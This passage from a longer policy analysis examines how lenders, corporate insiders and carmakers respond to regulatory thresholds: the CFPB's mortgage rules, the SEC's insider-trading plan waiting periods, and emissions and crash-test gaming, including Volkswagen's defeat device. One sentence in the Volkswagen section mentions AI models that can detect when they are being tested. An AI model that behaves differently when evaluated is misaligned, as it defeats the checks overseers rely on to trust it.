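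Before 2014, jumbo borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above and below 43 percent paid almost the same interest rate. Afterwards, those above 43 percent paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more. The increase began at exactly 43 percent and was about the same at 44 percent as at 50. A lender worried about missed payments would presumably charge more as the ratio rose, so the flat premium seems to be a charge for losing legal protection. It was small, costing the average jumbo borrower who refinanced after five years between $1,700 and $2,600. The CFPB's forecast was fairly good: it had predicted that legal risk would add 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points to lenders' costs.

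The CFPB's forecast of lending was much worse. It had expected few borrowers to lose access to credit, but in 2014 there were fewer than half as many jumbo loans at a debt-to-income ratio of 44 percent as at 43 percent.

To measure the bunching, DeFusco and colleagues took the 2013 distribution of jumbo loans across debt-to-income ratios and adjusted it by the change among exempt loans between 2013 and 2014. They couldn't just fit a smooth curve through the data, because many lenders already stopped at 45 percent out of habit, following Fannie Mae. When they tested the method on earlier years, which had no new rule to detect, it reproduced the actual distribution fairly well.

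DeFusco and colleagues found that about 35 percent of the fixed-rate jumbo loans they expected above the 43 percent limit in 2014 were missing. Loans equal to 20 percent of the expected number had moved to the limit or just below it. The other 15 percent had disappeared, a loss of at least $600 million in lending. The share that disappeared ranges from 9 to 18 percent under different assumptions about where the cluster of loans near the limit begins. Including adjustable-rate loans lowers that share to 10 percent and raises the share that moved below the limit to about a third. This suggests that some borrowers switched to an adjustable rate to qualify, but DeFusco and colleagues calculate that switching explains at most an eighth of the missing fixed-rate loans.

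The method assumes that the limit did not affect borrowers at or below 38 percent. But some of them may have moved up toward the limit, for example from 36 to 42 percent, because lenders now considered 42 safe. The method would wrongly count these borrowers as having come down from above the limit. There were probably few of them, since the distribution below 38 percent looked much the same in 2013 and 2014.

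Most of the missing loans seem to reflect lenders' decisions. The average jumbo borrower above the 43 percent limit in 2013 had a debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent and a loan of $622,000, and would have had to borrow at least 4.4 percent less to qualify. Earlier research on how borrowers respond to interest rates implies that a premium of this size would lead them to cut their loans by less than half a percent, so many lenders must have refused to lend above the limit.

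One reason may be that lenders often rely on brokers to collect a borrower's documents. Above 43 percent, the lender's defense depends on how well the broker did that, which the lender can't easily check. The share of jumbo loans that came through brokers and other third parties fell by about 30 percentage points above the limit, relative to the share below it. Lenders that dealt with borrowers themselves were more willing to keep making loans above it.

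### The CFPB's larger estimate

The CFPB's own assessment used more detailed data, including applications to nine large lenders. It estimates that the rule displaced 63 to 70 percent of approved home-purchase applications between 2014 and 2016 from people who had ratios above 43 percent and couldn't use the exemption. That came to 1.5 to 2 percent of all the home-purchase loans these lenders made, and cost them $20 million to $26 million a year in profit.

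This is far more than 15 percent, or even 35 percent. But someone turned away by one of the nine lenders could still borrow from another lender or reapply with a lower ratio. The CFPB's figure is therefore a better measure of how large lenders behaved than of how many people ended up without a mortgage.

The assessment also found less evidence of a price increase. None of the nine lenders charged extra for loans outside the safe harbor, and only 23 of the 204 lenders that answered a CFPB survey did. These findings may be compatible with the higher rates in the loan data, because if most lenders refused these borrowers, the rates would reflect what the remaining lenders charged.

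More troubling, approval rates fell for borrowers at every level of income and credit score, and the average credit score of rejected applicants rose. The CFPB concluded that lenders were mostly trying to avoid lawsuits rather than borrowers who were unlikely to repay. This is collateral harm, as in the Texas schools. Five years after the rule took effect, DeFusco and colleagues wrote that no borrower had yet sued under it, so the lawsuits lenders feared were still mostly hypothetical.

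Lenders were less cautious with borrowers who wanted to refinance. Approvals for those with high debt-to-income ratios dropped in 2014 and then gradually recovered, probably because a record of past payments is good evidence in court that the borrower could pay.

### Whether the limit prevented defaults

The loans the limit stopped do not seem to have been especially risky, which makes the case for it much weaker. DeFusco and colleagues checked this with loans from 2005 to 2008, when a limit would have been most useful. Among jumbo loans, borrowers with ratios above 43 percent defaulted about as often as similar borrowers with ratios between 38 and 43 percent. In the whole market, default rates were only modestly higher at higher ratios. At least 11 percent of 2008 loans defaulted. If a 43 percent limit had covered every loan that year and lenders had responded as they did in 2014, the five-year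 default rate would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points. Even if the ratio had predicted default far better than it did, the rate would have fallen by only 0.7 points.

That calculation applies the behavior of jumbo lenders in a calm year to the whole market in a crisis, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the CFPB's data on actual loans after 2014 support a similar conclusion. The share of high-ratio loans outside the safe harbor that fell 60 days behind within two years stayed at 0.6 percent, though it had little room to fall because lenders had already become cautious. These loans, which lenders had to defend, did perform better than exempt loans with ratios above 43 percent, for which the share rose from 0.6 to 1.0 percent.

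*How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a summary by Rice Business, at Johnson's university, concludes that the rule wrongly assumed a strong link between debt ratios and default. That is a fair criticism of the 43 percent limit, but the rule also restricts loan features such as undocumented income and low starting payments that later jump. Between 50 and 60 percent of the 2005–2007 mortgages that went into foreclosure within two years had features that the rule restricts. Lenders had largely stopped making such loans before 2014, so the restrictions can't be credited with ending them, though they may keep them from coming back in the next boom. DeFusco and colleagues add that lower debt might help households keep spending in a recession, but they didn't measure this effect.

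### From the ratio to the price

The CFPB had to decide what to do before the exemption expired. If the exemption ended and the 43 percent limit stayed, the limit would apply to most of the market. The CFPB had once estimated that 76 percent of the loans made in 2011 would have had a safe harbor without the exemption, and an industry estimate put the share of loans that would qualify as low as 52 percent. DeFusco and colleagues roughly extrapolated that home-purchase lending would fall by $12 billion a year.

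In December 2020, the CFPB replaced the debt-to-income limit with a price test in a final rule in the Federal Register (2020). A loan now qualifies if its APR is less than 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark, and the safe harbor still ends at 1.5 points. With a benchmark of 6.5 percent, a lender has full protection below 8 percent and a rebuttable presumption from 8 percent up to 8.75 percent. Smaller loans have higher limits because fixed costs make up more of their price. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Ability to Repay Qualified Mortgage Rules* (2020) notes that lenders must still verify income and debts, and consider either the debt-to-income ratio or the income a borrower has left after paying debts.

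The table shows how the change affects jumbo loans that meet all the other conditions.

| Debt ratio and price above benchmark | 43 percent rule | Price rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, 1 point | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
| 46 percent, 1 point | No presumption | Safe harbor |
| 40 percent, 2 points | Rebuttable presumption | Rebuttable presumption |
| 46 percent, 2 points | No presumption | Rebuttable presumption |
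| 40 percent, 3 points | Rebuttable presumption | No presumption |

Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Finalizes Qualified Mortgage Changes* (2020) quotes the CFPB's argument that price is "a strong indicator of a consumer's ability to repay" and more flexible than the debt ratio alone. A lender sets the price based on the borrower's credit history, income and down payment, so the price reflects many facts that the ratio leaves out. The price is also harder to manipulate on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Single-Family Mortgage Pricing and Primary Market Policy Issues* explains that a borrower can pay higher fees for a lower interest rate, or the reverse, at the same APR. Shifting costs between fees and interest therefore doesn't help a lender pass the test. If a loan is slightly over the limit, the lender has to lower the price, which is good for the borrower.

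But price mainly measures the lender's risk, not the borrower's. A lender may offer a very good rate to someone who makes a 40 percent down payment but will struggle with the monthly payments, because it expects to recover its money by selling the house if the borrower defaults. Prices, unlike debt-to-income ratios, also depend on how optimistic lenders are. In a housing boom, lenders may charge risky borrowers little extra, so more of those loans would pass a price test just when the danger is growing.

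The Center for Responsible Lending (2020), a consumer group, supported the price test in a joint comment to the CFPB. But it asked the agency to deny the safe harbor to lenders that practiced price discrimination, which means charging some people more than others who are equally likely to repay. Under a price test, two borrowers with identical finances can have different legal rights because one got a worse deal. The group also warned about adjustable loans with a low rate for the first few years. By the end of 2010, 35.5 percent of such loans from 2005 to 2007 had been seriously delinquent at some point. To address this, the final rule makes lenders calculate the APR from the highest rate the loan could reach in its first five years.

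Perhaps surprisingly, the consumer group wanted the safe harbor to extend to 2 points instead of 1.5, which would have given more lenders full protection. That makes sense if the main danger is that lenders refuse good borrowers, as the evidence on the 43 percent limit suggests.

There is much less evidence on the price test itself. Lenders could keep using the old 43 percent route through September 2022, according to MBA NewsLink's *MBA Chart of the Week, Sept. 24, 2021* (2021), so data from the first year and a half include loans made under both tests. Researchers could look for bunching just below 1.5 and 2.25 points, but they would also have to find out whether lenders had cut their prices or had stopped serving borrowers they would have charged more.

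### The rule in 2026

The CFPB also issued a companion rule, described in Hunton's *CFPB Issues Final Rules Relating to General QMs and Seasoned QMs*, that lets some loans "season" into the safe harbor without relying on a debt-to-income ratio or a price. The lender generally has to keep the loan for three years, during which the borrower misses almost no payments. Three years of payments are better evidence of ability to repay than any ratio or price, but the lender bears the legal risk during that time.

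The current proposals also favor lenders that keep their loans. In a March 2026 order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, President Trump told the CFPB to consider a broader safe harbor for loans kept by banks with less than $100 billion in assets. He also asked for looser caps on fees for small mortgages and lighter underwriting requirements. The 2014 rule already let small lenders go above 43 percent on loans they kept. The reasoning is that a bank that will lose money on a bad loan has its own reason to check the borrower's finances. But that reason is weaker if the bank can sell the house for more than the debt.

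The order only asks the CFPB to consider these changes. In June, Nunes (2026), in *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB*, reported that industry experts expected small lenders to get some flexibility on the ability-to-repay rules. The CFPB's July request for comment was about other things, mainly disclosures, the right to cancel a refinancing, and reverse mortgages (Wolak, 2026, *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*). The 1.5 and 2.25 point thresholds were still in force then.

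## Insider trading plans: adding a waiting period to a safe harbor

In December 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, added a minimum waiting period to a safe harbor that had contained no numbers. For more than twenty years, executives had been able to adopt a plan to sell their company's stock, start selling the same day, and use the plan as a defense against a charge of insider trading.

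### The defense and its two gaps

Directors and executives often own a lot of their company's stock and regularly know things that other investors don't, such as the next quarter's results. Trading on important information of this kind is illegal, but in the 1990s federal courts disagreed about how closely the information had to be connected to the trade. According to the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), Rule 10b5-1 settled the question in 2000 by making it enough that the person was aware of the information when trading.

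On its own, that test would catch an executive who decides in March to sell shares in June to pay for a house, and hears in May that a big customer is leaving. The rule therefore includes a defense for trades that insiders arrange before they learn the information, through a written plan, a binding contract or instructions to someone else. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date of the trades, contain a formula for them, or leave the decisions to someone who doesn't have the information. The insider must enter into the arrangement in good faith. Romeo and Dye, in an early account of the rule, called the defense in effect a safe harbor. Insiders may still sell without a plan if they have no inside information at the time.

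The original rule had two gaps. It set no minimum time between adopting a plan and trading, and it let insiders cancel a plan at any time, even because of inside information. The SEC allowed such cancellations because it reasoned that there can be no securities fraud without a trade. Suppose a drug company executive schedules a sale for just before the results of a clinical trial. If the executive learns that the trial is going well, they can cancel and sell later at a higher price, and if it is going badly, they can let the sale go ahead.

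### The evidence of abuse

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that planned sales tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly. A 2006 version of the study covered more than 100,000 trades by over 3,000 executives. Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny* reports that planned trades beat the market by more than 6 percent over six months, compared with 1.9 percent for executives at the same companies who traded without plans. (A sale beats the market if the stock does worse than the market afterwards.)

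That research depended on plans that insiders had chosen to disclose. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used a better source, the forms that executives file when they sell restricted stock, which include the plan's adoption date. Almost all of these forms reached the SEC on paper, and the agency destroyed them after 90 days, so the researchers bought scanned copies from a data company. Their data covered 20,595 plans from 2016 to 2020, with 10,123 executives and $105.3 billion in sales. The table shows how the stock performed against its industry in the six months after a sale.

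| Timing of the first sale | Share of plans | Return relative to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of adoption | 14 percent | −2.5 percent |
| 30 to 60 days after adoption | 25 percent | −1.5 percent |
| More than 60 days after adoption | 61 percent | No sign of avoided losses |
| Before that quarter's earnings announcement | 38 percent | −2 to −3 percent |
| After that quarter's earnings announcement | 62 percent | No sign of avoided losses |

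About half of the plans contained only one trade, and a single-trade plan is hard to distinguish from an ordinary order to sell. Insiders with single-trade plans avoided losses however long the wait, and those with short waits avoided the most, about 4 percent. Insiders whose plans had several trades avoided losses only when selling began within 30 days.

These averages can't prove that any particular executive cheated, and the typical gain was modest, at about $14,000 (2.5 percent of $573,000, the median sale under the quickest plans). But the total can be large. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than if they had waited three months.

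Other research is more favorable to the original rule. In *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that chief executives' planned sales were generally less opportunistic than their unplanned ones, but that planned sales were more opportunistic when they made up a larger share of the executive's wealth in the company.

Larcker and colleagues' results were also a problematic justification for a compulsory wait, because the executives had chosen how long to wait. Those who chose six months may simply have been more honest, and nobody could tell from these data how the others would behave if they had to wait too.

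### Why waiting removes the reward

There was still good reason to expect a waiting period to help, because inside information loses its value once it becomes public. Suppose an executive knows of a problem that will cut the share price by 10 percent when it comes out. Selling $1 million of stock today avoids a loss of $100,000. If the problem has an even chance of coming out in any 30-day period, the chance that it is still secret after 90 days is one in eight, so the expected gain from a sale planned today and made after 90 days is $12,500. If the inside information is the company's quarterly results, the gain falls to zero when the wait lasts until the company has published them.

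An insider who sells as soon as the waiting period ends usually has little secret information left to exploit, so it matters much less if many insiders sell at the first opportunity. By contrast, lenders could meet the 43 percent debt limit without making the borrower any safer. The waiting period is also easy to check, whereas the SEC acknowledges that outsiders have difficulty telling what an insider knew when they adopted a plan.

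A waiting period is a much weaker safeguard when inside information stays secret for longer than the period lasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025) points out that even an executive who adopted a plan innocently can still manage the company's reported earnings to get a better price on the scheduled day.

Requiring insiders to announce sales in advance is another way to remove the reward for trading on inside information. *Disclosing and cooling-off*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a theoretical model in which an insider under this requirement can't earn excess returns, however short the wait. A longer wait then hurts small investors in the model, because the price takes longer to reflect the insider's information and better-informed traders have more time to profit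 at their expense. China requires insiders to announce sales 15 days ahead. The US rule has no such requirement, so the case for a long wait is stronger in the US.

### The 2022 amendments

The SEC first proposed a wait of 120 days for directors and officers. A quarter lasts about 90 days and companies take 30 days on average to announce their results, so 120 days would generally carry an insider past the results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. Many companies and law firms called this too long, and some wanted 30 days, while a group of senators asked for 180. The final rule has these main conditions, which are still in the current text in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*:

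- Directors and officers must wait until 90 days after adopting the plan or two business days after the company files its financial report for that quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days.
- Other individuals must wait 30 days. Companies buying back their own stock don't have to wait.
- An insider generally can't have overlapping plans, and can use a single-trade plan only once in 12 months.
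- Directors and officers must certify that they have no inside information when they adopt the plan. Everyone must act in good faith for as long as it lasts.

Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as adopting a new plan, so the wait starts again. Companies must disclose each quarter which directors and officers have adopted or ended plans, and insiders must tick a box when they report a trade made under a plan.

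If a company files its first-quarter report on Tuesday, May 5, 2026, the end of an officer's waiting period depends on when in the quarter the officer adopted the plan.

| Plan adopted | 90 days later | Two business days after the report | 120 days later | Wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 | April 2 | May 7 | May 2 | May 2 |
| January 20 | April 20 | May 7 | May 20 | May 7 |
| March 20 | June 18 | May 7 | July 18 | June 18 |

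The officer who adopts a plan on January 2 may be able to sell shortly before the first-quarter report. That is probably not a serious weakness, because the officer knows little on the second day of a quarter about how the quarter will turn out. The officer may well know the previous quarter's results, but the company will normally have published those by May.

The SEC kept the general conditions of good faith and no inside information alongside the numerical ones, much as HIPAA pairs its list of identifiers with an "actual knowledge" condition. An insider who waits 90 days can therefore still lose the defense if their inside information remains valuable.

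### What insiders did after 2023

The waiting periods took effect on February 27, 2023. Kim and colleagues studied 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024, about half of them made under plans. Among planned sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Some of the remaining quick sales came from plans that predated the amendments. Several hundred others didn't meet the new conditions, which leaves the sellers without the defense but isn't illegal in itself.

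As one would expect, most sales that would once have come within 90 days of a plan's adoption moved to between 90 and 120 days after it. Researchers can use share prices after each sale to measure separately whether insiders were still avoiding losses.

By that measure the reform seems to have worked. Before the amendments, share prices typically rose before a planned sale and fell after it. After the amendments, returns were 1.9 percentage points higher over the 30 days following a planned sale and 6.3 points higher over 180 days. Planned sales were also 3.4 points less likely to come before disappointing earnings. Returns after unplanned sales rose too, but by 1.2 points less over 30 days and 3.9 points less over 180.

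That comparison matters because the stock market did badly in 2022 and well in the following years. When Kim and colleagues leave out the 2022 downturn, the results for returns still hold, but the fall in planned sales before disappointing earnings is clear only in comparison with unplanned sales.

Critics had warned that insiders would abandon plans and trade without them, but the share of sales under plans fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.3 percent. It fell by 8.6 points more among insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. These insiders made far fewer planned sales and about as many unplanned sales as before, so most of the abuse doesn't seem to have moved to unplanned sales. Some of their unplanned sales still appear well timed, but only in the 30-day returns.

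Cancellation remains a problem. Kim and colleagues found 311 cases between June 2023 and June 2025 in which insiders ended plans early, and share prices tended to rise afterwards. Companies disclosed the cancellations an average of 82 days later, too late to be of much use to investors. Faster disclosure might help, as it seems to have done with gifts of stock. Insiders used to report gifts long after making them, which let them backdate a gift to a day when the share price, and so their tax deduction, was high. The amendments cut the average reporting delay from 55 days to five, and the suspicious price pattern around large gifts disappeared.

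The reform may also have had a drawback. Insider sales carry information, and share prices at the companies that had relied most on quick sales seem to have become slightly less efficient at reflecting it.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the waiting period. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, argue that companies were tightening their own controls at the same time. Law firms had been urging them to do so since 2020, and one had recommended waiting periods before the SEC required them. The improvement was concentrated in companies where quick sales had been most common, which both explanations predict. But the timing suggests that the rule was at least responsible for the end of quick sales. Their share stayed near 30 percent until the amendments took effect and then dropped almost to zero, which gradual tightening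 can't easily explain.

### The Ontrak case

Fear of prosecution may have contributed too. On March 1, 2023, two days after the waiting periods took effect, the authorities announced charges against Terren Peizer, the chief executive of the healthcare company Ontrak. Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) summarizes the allegations that Peizer sold almost $20 million of stock under two plans while knowing that Ontrak's largest customer was unhappy, and avoided more than $12.7 million in losses. He allegedly adopted the second plan minutes after Ontrak's chief negotiator warned that the customer would probably leave. The customer left six days later, and the stock fell by more than 44 percent.

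With a 90-day wait, sales under the second plan could not have begun until almost three months after that fall. The old rule had no wait, so prosecutors had to prove what Peizer knew and intended. In June 2024 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading. According to ABC News' *Ex-CEO of Nevada-based health care company Ontrak convicted*, this was the Justice Department's first case based exclusively on Rule 10b5-1. One of his lawyers said that Peizer had relied on the management team's advice and had not acted in bad faith. The trial judge upheld the verdict and in June 2025 sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

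President Trump pardoned Peizer in January 2026. In March, according to the defense firm King & Spalding (2026), the judge dismissed the criminal judgment and canceled the order to forfeit the money. The SEC moved to drop its civil case on August 7, 2026, saying it was exercising its discretion.

Kim and colleagues' trading data end in 2024, when the conviction still stood. If planned sales after the pardon still show no sign of avoided losses, that will strengthen the case that the waiting period, more than fear of prosecution, explains the improvement.

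## Cars: emissions and crash tests

A carmaker can't avoid an emissions test the way an executive can avoid the 90-day wait by selling shares without a plan. Every car on sale in the US needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to get one the manufacturer must certify that the car meets federal limits, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In the European Union (EU), a national authority must approve each new type of car. These limits are bright-line rules, so a manufacturer whose car fails can't argue that it took reasonable care.

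Passing a compulsory test can also give less protection than a safe harbor. Under 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), compliance with a federal vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." Someone hurt in a car that met every standard can still sue and argue that a careful company would have done more. The federal standard is therefore a minimum, though courts sometimes make an exception. A Justice Department brief in *Geier v. American Honda* cites both this clause and another that bars states from adopting different safety standards. The Supreme Court ruled for Honda in that case in 2000, because a lawsuit over a missing airbag conflicted with a federal standard meant to give carmakers a choice of restraints.

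The EU comes closer to a safe harbor with products such as toys and machinery. Legislation sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed technical standards for meeting them. A product that follows one of these "harmonized" standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. The manufacturer may choose another design, but then has to show that the product meets the requirements. The EU's AI Act uses the same presumption for high-risk systems.

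Car tests aren't safe harbors, but they give manufacturers a similar reason to aim just to meet the threshold. They are also unusually easy to study, because anyone with the right equipment can drive the car on a road and compare the result with the test.

### The laboratory cycle and the road

In a laboratory emissions test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The rollers resist the wheels to imitate air drag and friction. A fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also means engineers know in advance exactly what the car will have to do. In 2017 the EU began replacing its old schedule, the New European Driving Cycle, which had not changed since the 1990s.

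The EU adopted carbon dioxide (CO2) limits for new cars in 2009. The limits apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells, and manufacturers that exceed them pay penalties. The industry met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometer two years early. The official average fell from 170 grams in 2001 to 119 in 2017.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has compared these figures with emissions on the road. In its report *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) combined data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and road tests. In 2001 the average new car emitted about 8 percent more CO2 on the road than in the test, and in 2017 it emitted 39 percent more. Using the gap in German drivers' logs, they estimate that real emissions fell by only 19 grams,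 from 182 to 163, while the test figures fell by 51 grams.

People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but a German survey designed to represent the population gave similar results. Any such bias would also have to grow every year to explain the trend.

Some of the gap comes from equipment the test leaves out, such as air conditioning, but most of its growth seems to come from manufacturers learning to get better results on the test. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate by Kühlwein that the rollers' resistance settings explain more than a third of the gap. Manufacturers supplied these settings, and independent laboratories that measured the same resistance got higher values. Stewart and colleagues attributed more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory, such as starting with a fully charged battery. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer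 redesigned a model, because that was when its engineers had the best chance to tune the car to the test.

It stopped growing after 2015. By then manufacturers had met their target and had little reason to lower the official figures further until the next target, in 2020. They may also have run out of flexibilities to use.

### Volkswagen

A manufacturer that tests its cars at the favorable end of every permitted range is exploiting the rules, but it isn't necessarily breaking them. A car tested this way still behaves the same on the test rollers as on the road under the same conditions. Volkswagen's diesels behaved differently because their software detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them.

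The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Each car must meet a limit on NOx emissions. Researchers had already measured high NOx from diesels on European roads. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that did the testing, the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the US to show European legislators that low NOx was feasible. In spring 2013 the center put portable equipment in three cars. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California and one trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

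WVU Today (2015) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx on the road and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The team delivered its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars had software that US law calls a defeat device. The EPA issued a notice of violation two weeks later.

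The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 US cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, emitted up to 40 times the standard. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had already agreed to a separate multibillion-dollar settlement over the cars.

Volkswagen's cars had passed the test, so a numerical limit alone would have given regulators little to enforce. They could act because the Clean Air Act separately bans defeat devices, much as the rule for trading plans includes a good-faith condition. After the scandal, the EPA also began screening cars for defeat devices. AI evaluators now face a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

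The excess went well beyond one company. The ICCT (2017) reported that in 11 major markets, light diesel vehicles that met the limit in the laboratory emitted an average of 2.3 times as much on the road. In a later review of European diesels from before road testing, the ICCT classified the NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages as "suspicious", meaning a prohibited defeat device was likely.

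The ICCT set these thresholds itself, so exceeding them doesn't establish that a manufacturer broke the law. The EU also bans defeat devices, but it lets manufacturers reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. Many manufacturers relied on this exception to reduce the controls in ordinary cool weather, until the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it narrowly. The line between tuning and fraud was therefore much less clear in Europe than in Volkswagen's American case.

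### Who gains when carmakers game the test

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the CO2 gap cost the average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses. However, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, conclude that buyers usually gain from the gaming, even when the official figures fool them. Gaming a test is cheaper than improving a car, and competition leads carmakers to pass some of the savings on to buyers.

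Suppose a manufacturer can lower a car's official emissions with technology that costs €1,000 and saves the owner €700 in fuel, or get the same official figure by tuning the car to the test for €100. If it passes on the full difference, the tuned car costs €900 less to buy and €700 more to run, so the buyer saves €200 overall. The €400 estimate compares a driver's fuel bill with the bill expected from the label, while this calculation compares the combined purchase and fuel costs of the two cars.

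The answer would change if the technology saved more than €900 in fuel, or if the manufacturer kept the difference. False figures can also lead people to choose the wrong car. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European market under a wide range of assumptions and found that the lower prices substantially outweighed the harm from bad information.

That result concerns buyers, but CO2 limits exist mainly to protect everyone else. Governments that base car taxes on official emissions also lose revenue. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate of about €10 billion across 11 European countries in 2016. Manufacturers that report realistic figures must spend more than their competitors to meet the same target.

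Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, studied the EU standard as a whole, using data from 1998 to 2011. Manufacturers cut official emissions by 14 percent through new technology and gaming, rather than by selling smaller cars. The standard missed its emissions target and didn't improve welfare. Reynaert attributes this partly to EU politics, which produced weak enforcement.

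### Road tests and fuel meters

The EU was already working on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. Members of the working group responsible for it supplied most of the data for an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesel cars, which covered 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometers. From 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory cycle for all emissions and a drive on public roads for NOx. Traffic, weather and hills vary between drives, so engineers can't tune a car to an exact schedule of speeds.

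Because road-test results vary, the EU allowed diesels to emit more on the road than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer. The road limit was at first 2.1 times that amount, or 168 milligrams, to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. It later fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams, a margin that allowed for errors in portable equipment. Even so, both road limits were far below what many diesels had been emitting. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from older ones.

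The official CO2 figure still comes from a laboratory test. The new test cycle is more realistic, and the gap between official and real-world emissions was much smaller when the cycle was introduced, but the gap has been growing again. The ICCT (2024) used German drivers' logs to estimate it at 14.1 percent for cars built in 2022.

New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, which provides a much larger source of data. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analyzes readings from about 8 million cars. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 to 19 percent for those registered in 2023. The paper's updated figures from drivers' logs are lower, at 11 to 12 percent, but also trend upward.

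The gap between official and actual emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids. They can run on a battery or a fuel engine, so their official emissions depend on the share of driving that the test procedure assumes is electric. If a car emits 170 grams per kilometer on its engine and nothing on its battery, and the formula assumes that 85 percent of driving is electric, the official figure is 25.5 grams. If the owner rarely charges the car and the true share is 25 percent, it emits 127.5 grams, five times as much. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted, on average, roughly five times their official figures.

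This can happen without anyone cheating. If a company provides its employees with plug-in hybrids and fuel cards, the employees may never plug the cars in. The manufacturer still gets credit for the electric driving that the formula assumes.

From 2018 to 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Most of the decline on the road came from battery-electric cars. Among all other cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and road emissions by only 1 percent. This is strong evidence that manufacturers can keep meeting a laboratory target while their fuel-burning cars hardly improve on the road.

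The EU corrected the emissions formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but newmobility.news (2026) reports that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later ones. Carmakers oppose the correction. The campaign group Transport & Environment defends it in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, citing meter data from 220,000 cars that show average emissions for 2024 at six times the official test figure.

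Meters also make a broader correction possible. EU law requires the European Commission to assess a mechanism that would adjust a manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap between its laboratory and real-world emissions grows. Díaz and colleagues think the mechanism could start in 2027. Manufacturers would then gain much less from tuning cars to the laboratory test, because any growth in the gap would count against them.

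### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that insurers fund, runs crash tests that aren't compulsory. It publishes ratings and gives awards, which manufacturers want because they help sell cars. In 2012 it introduced a test for crashes that involve only the front corner of a car, so most of the main structure can't absorb the impact. In the test, a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour.

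Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). These changes protect drivers on the road, unlike CO2 reductions that appear only in laboratory tests.

IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All seven had good ratings on the driver's side, but only one performed at that level on the passenger side.

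| Small SUV | Structure on the two sides | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Similar performance | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Similar performance | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Similar performance | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Looked alike, passenger side weaker | Acceptable |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Looked alike, passenger side weaker | Marginal |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Visibly different | Marginal |
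| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Visibly different | Poor |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue, a door pillar tore off.

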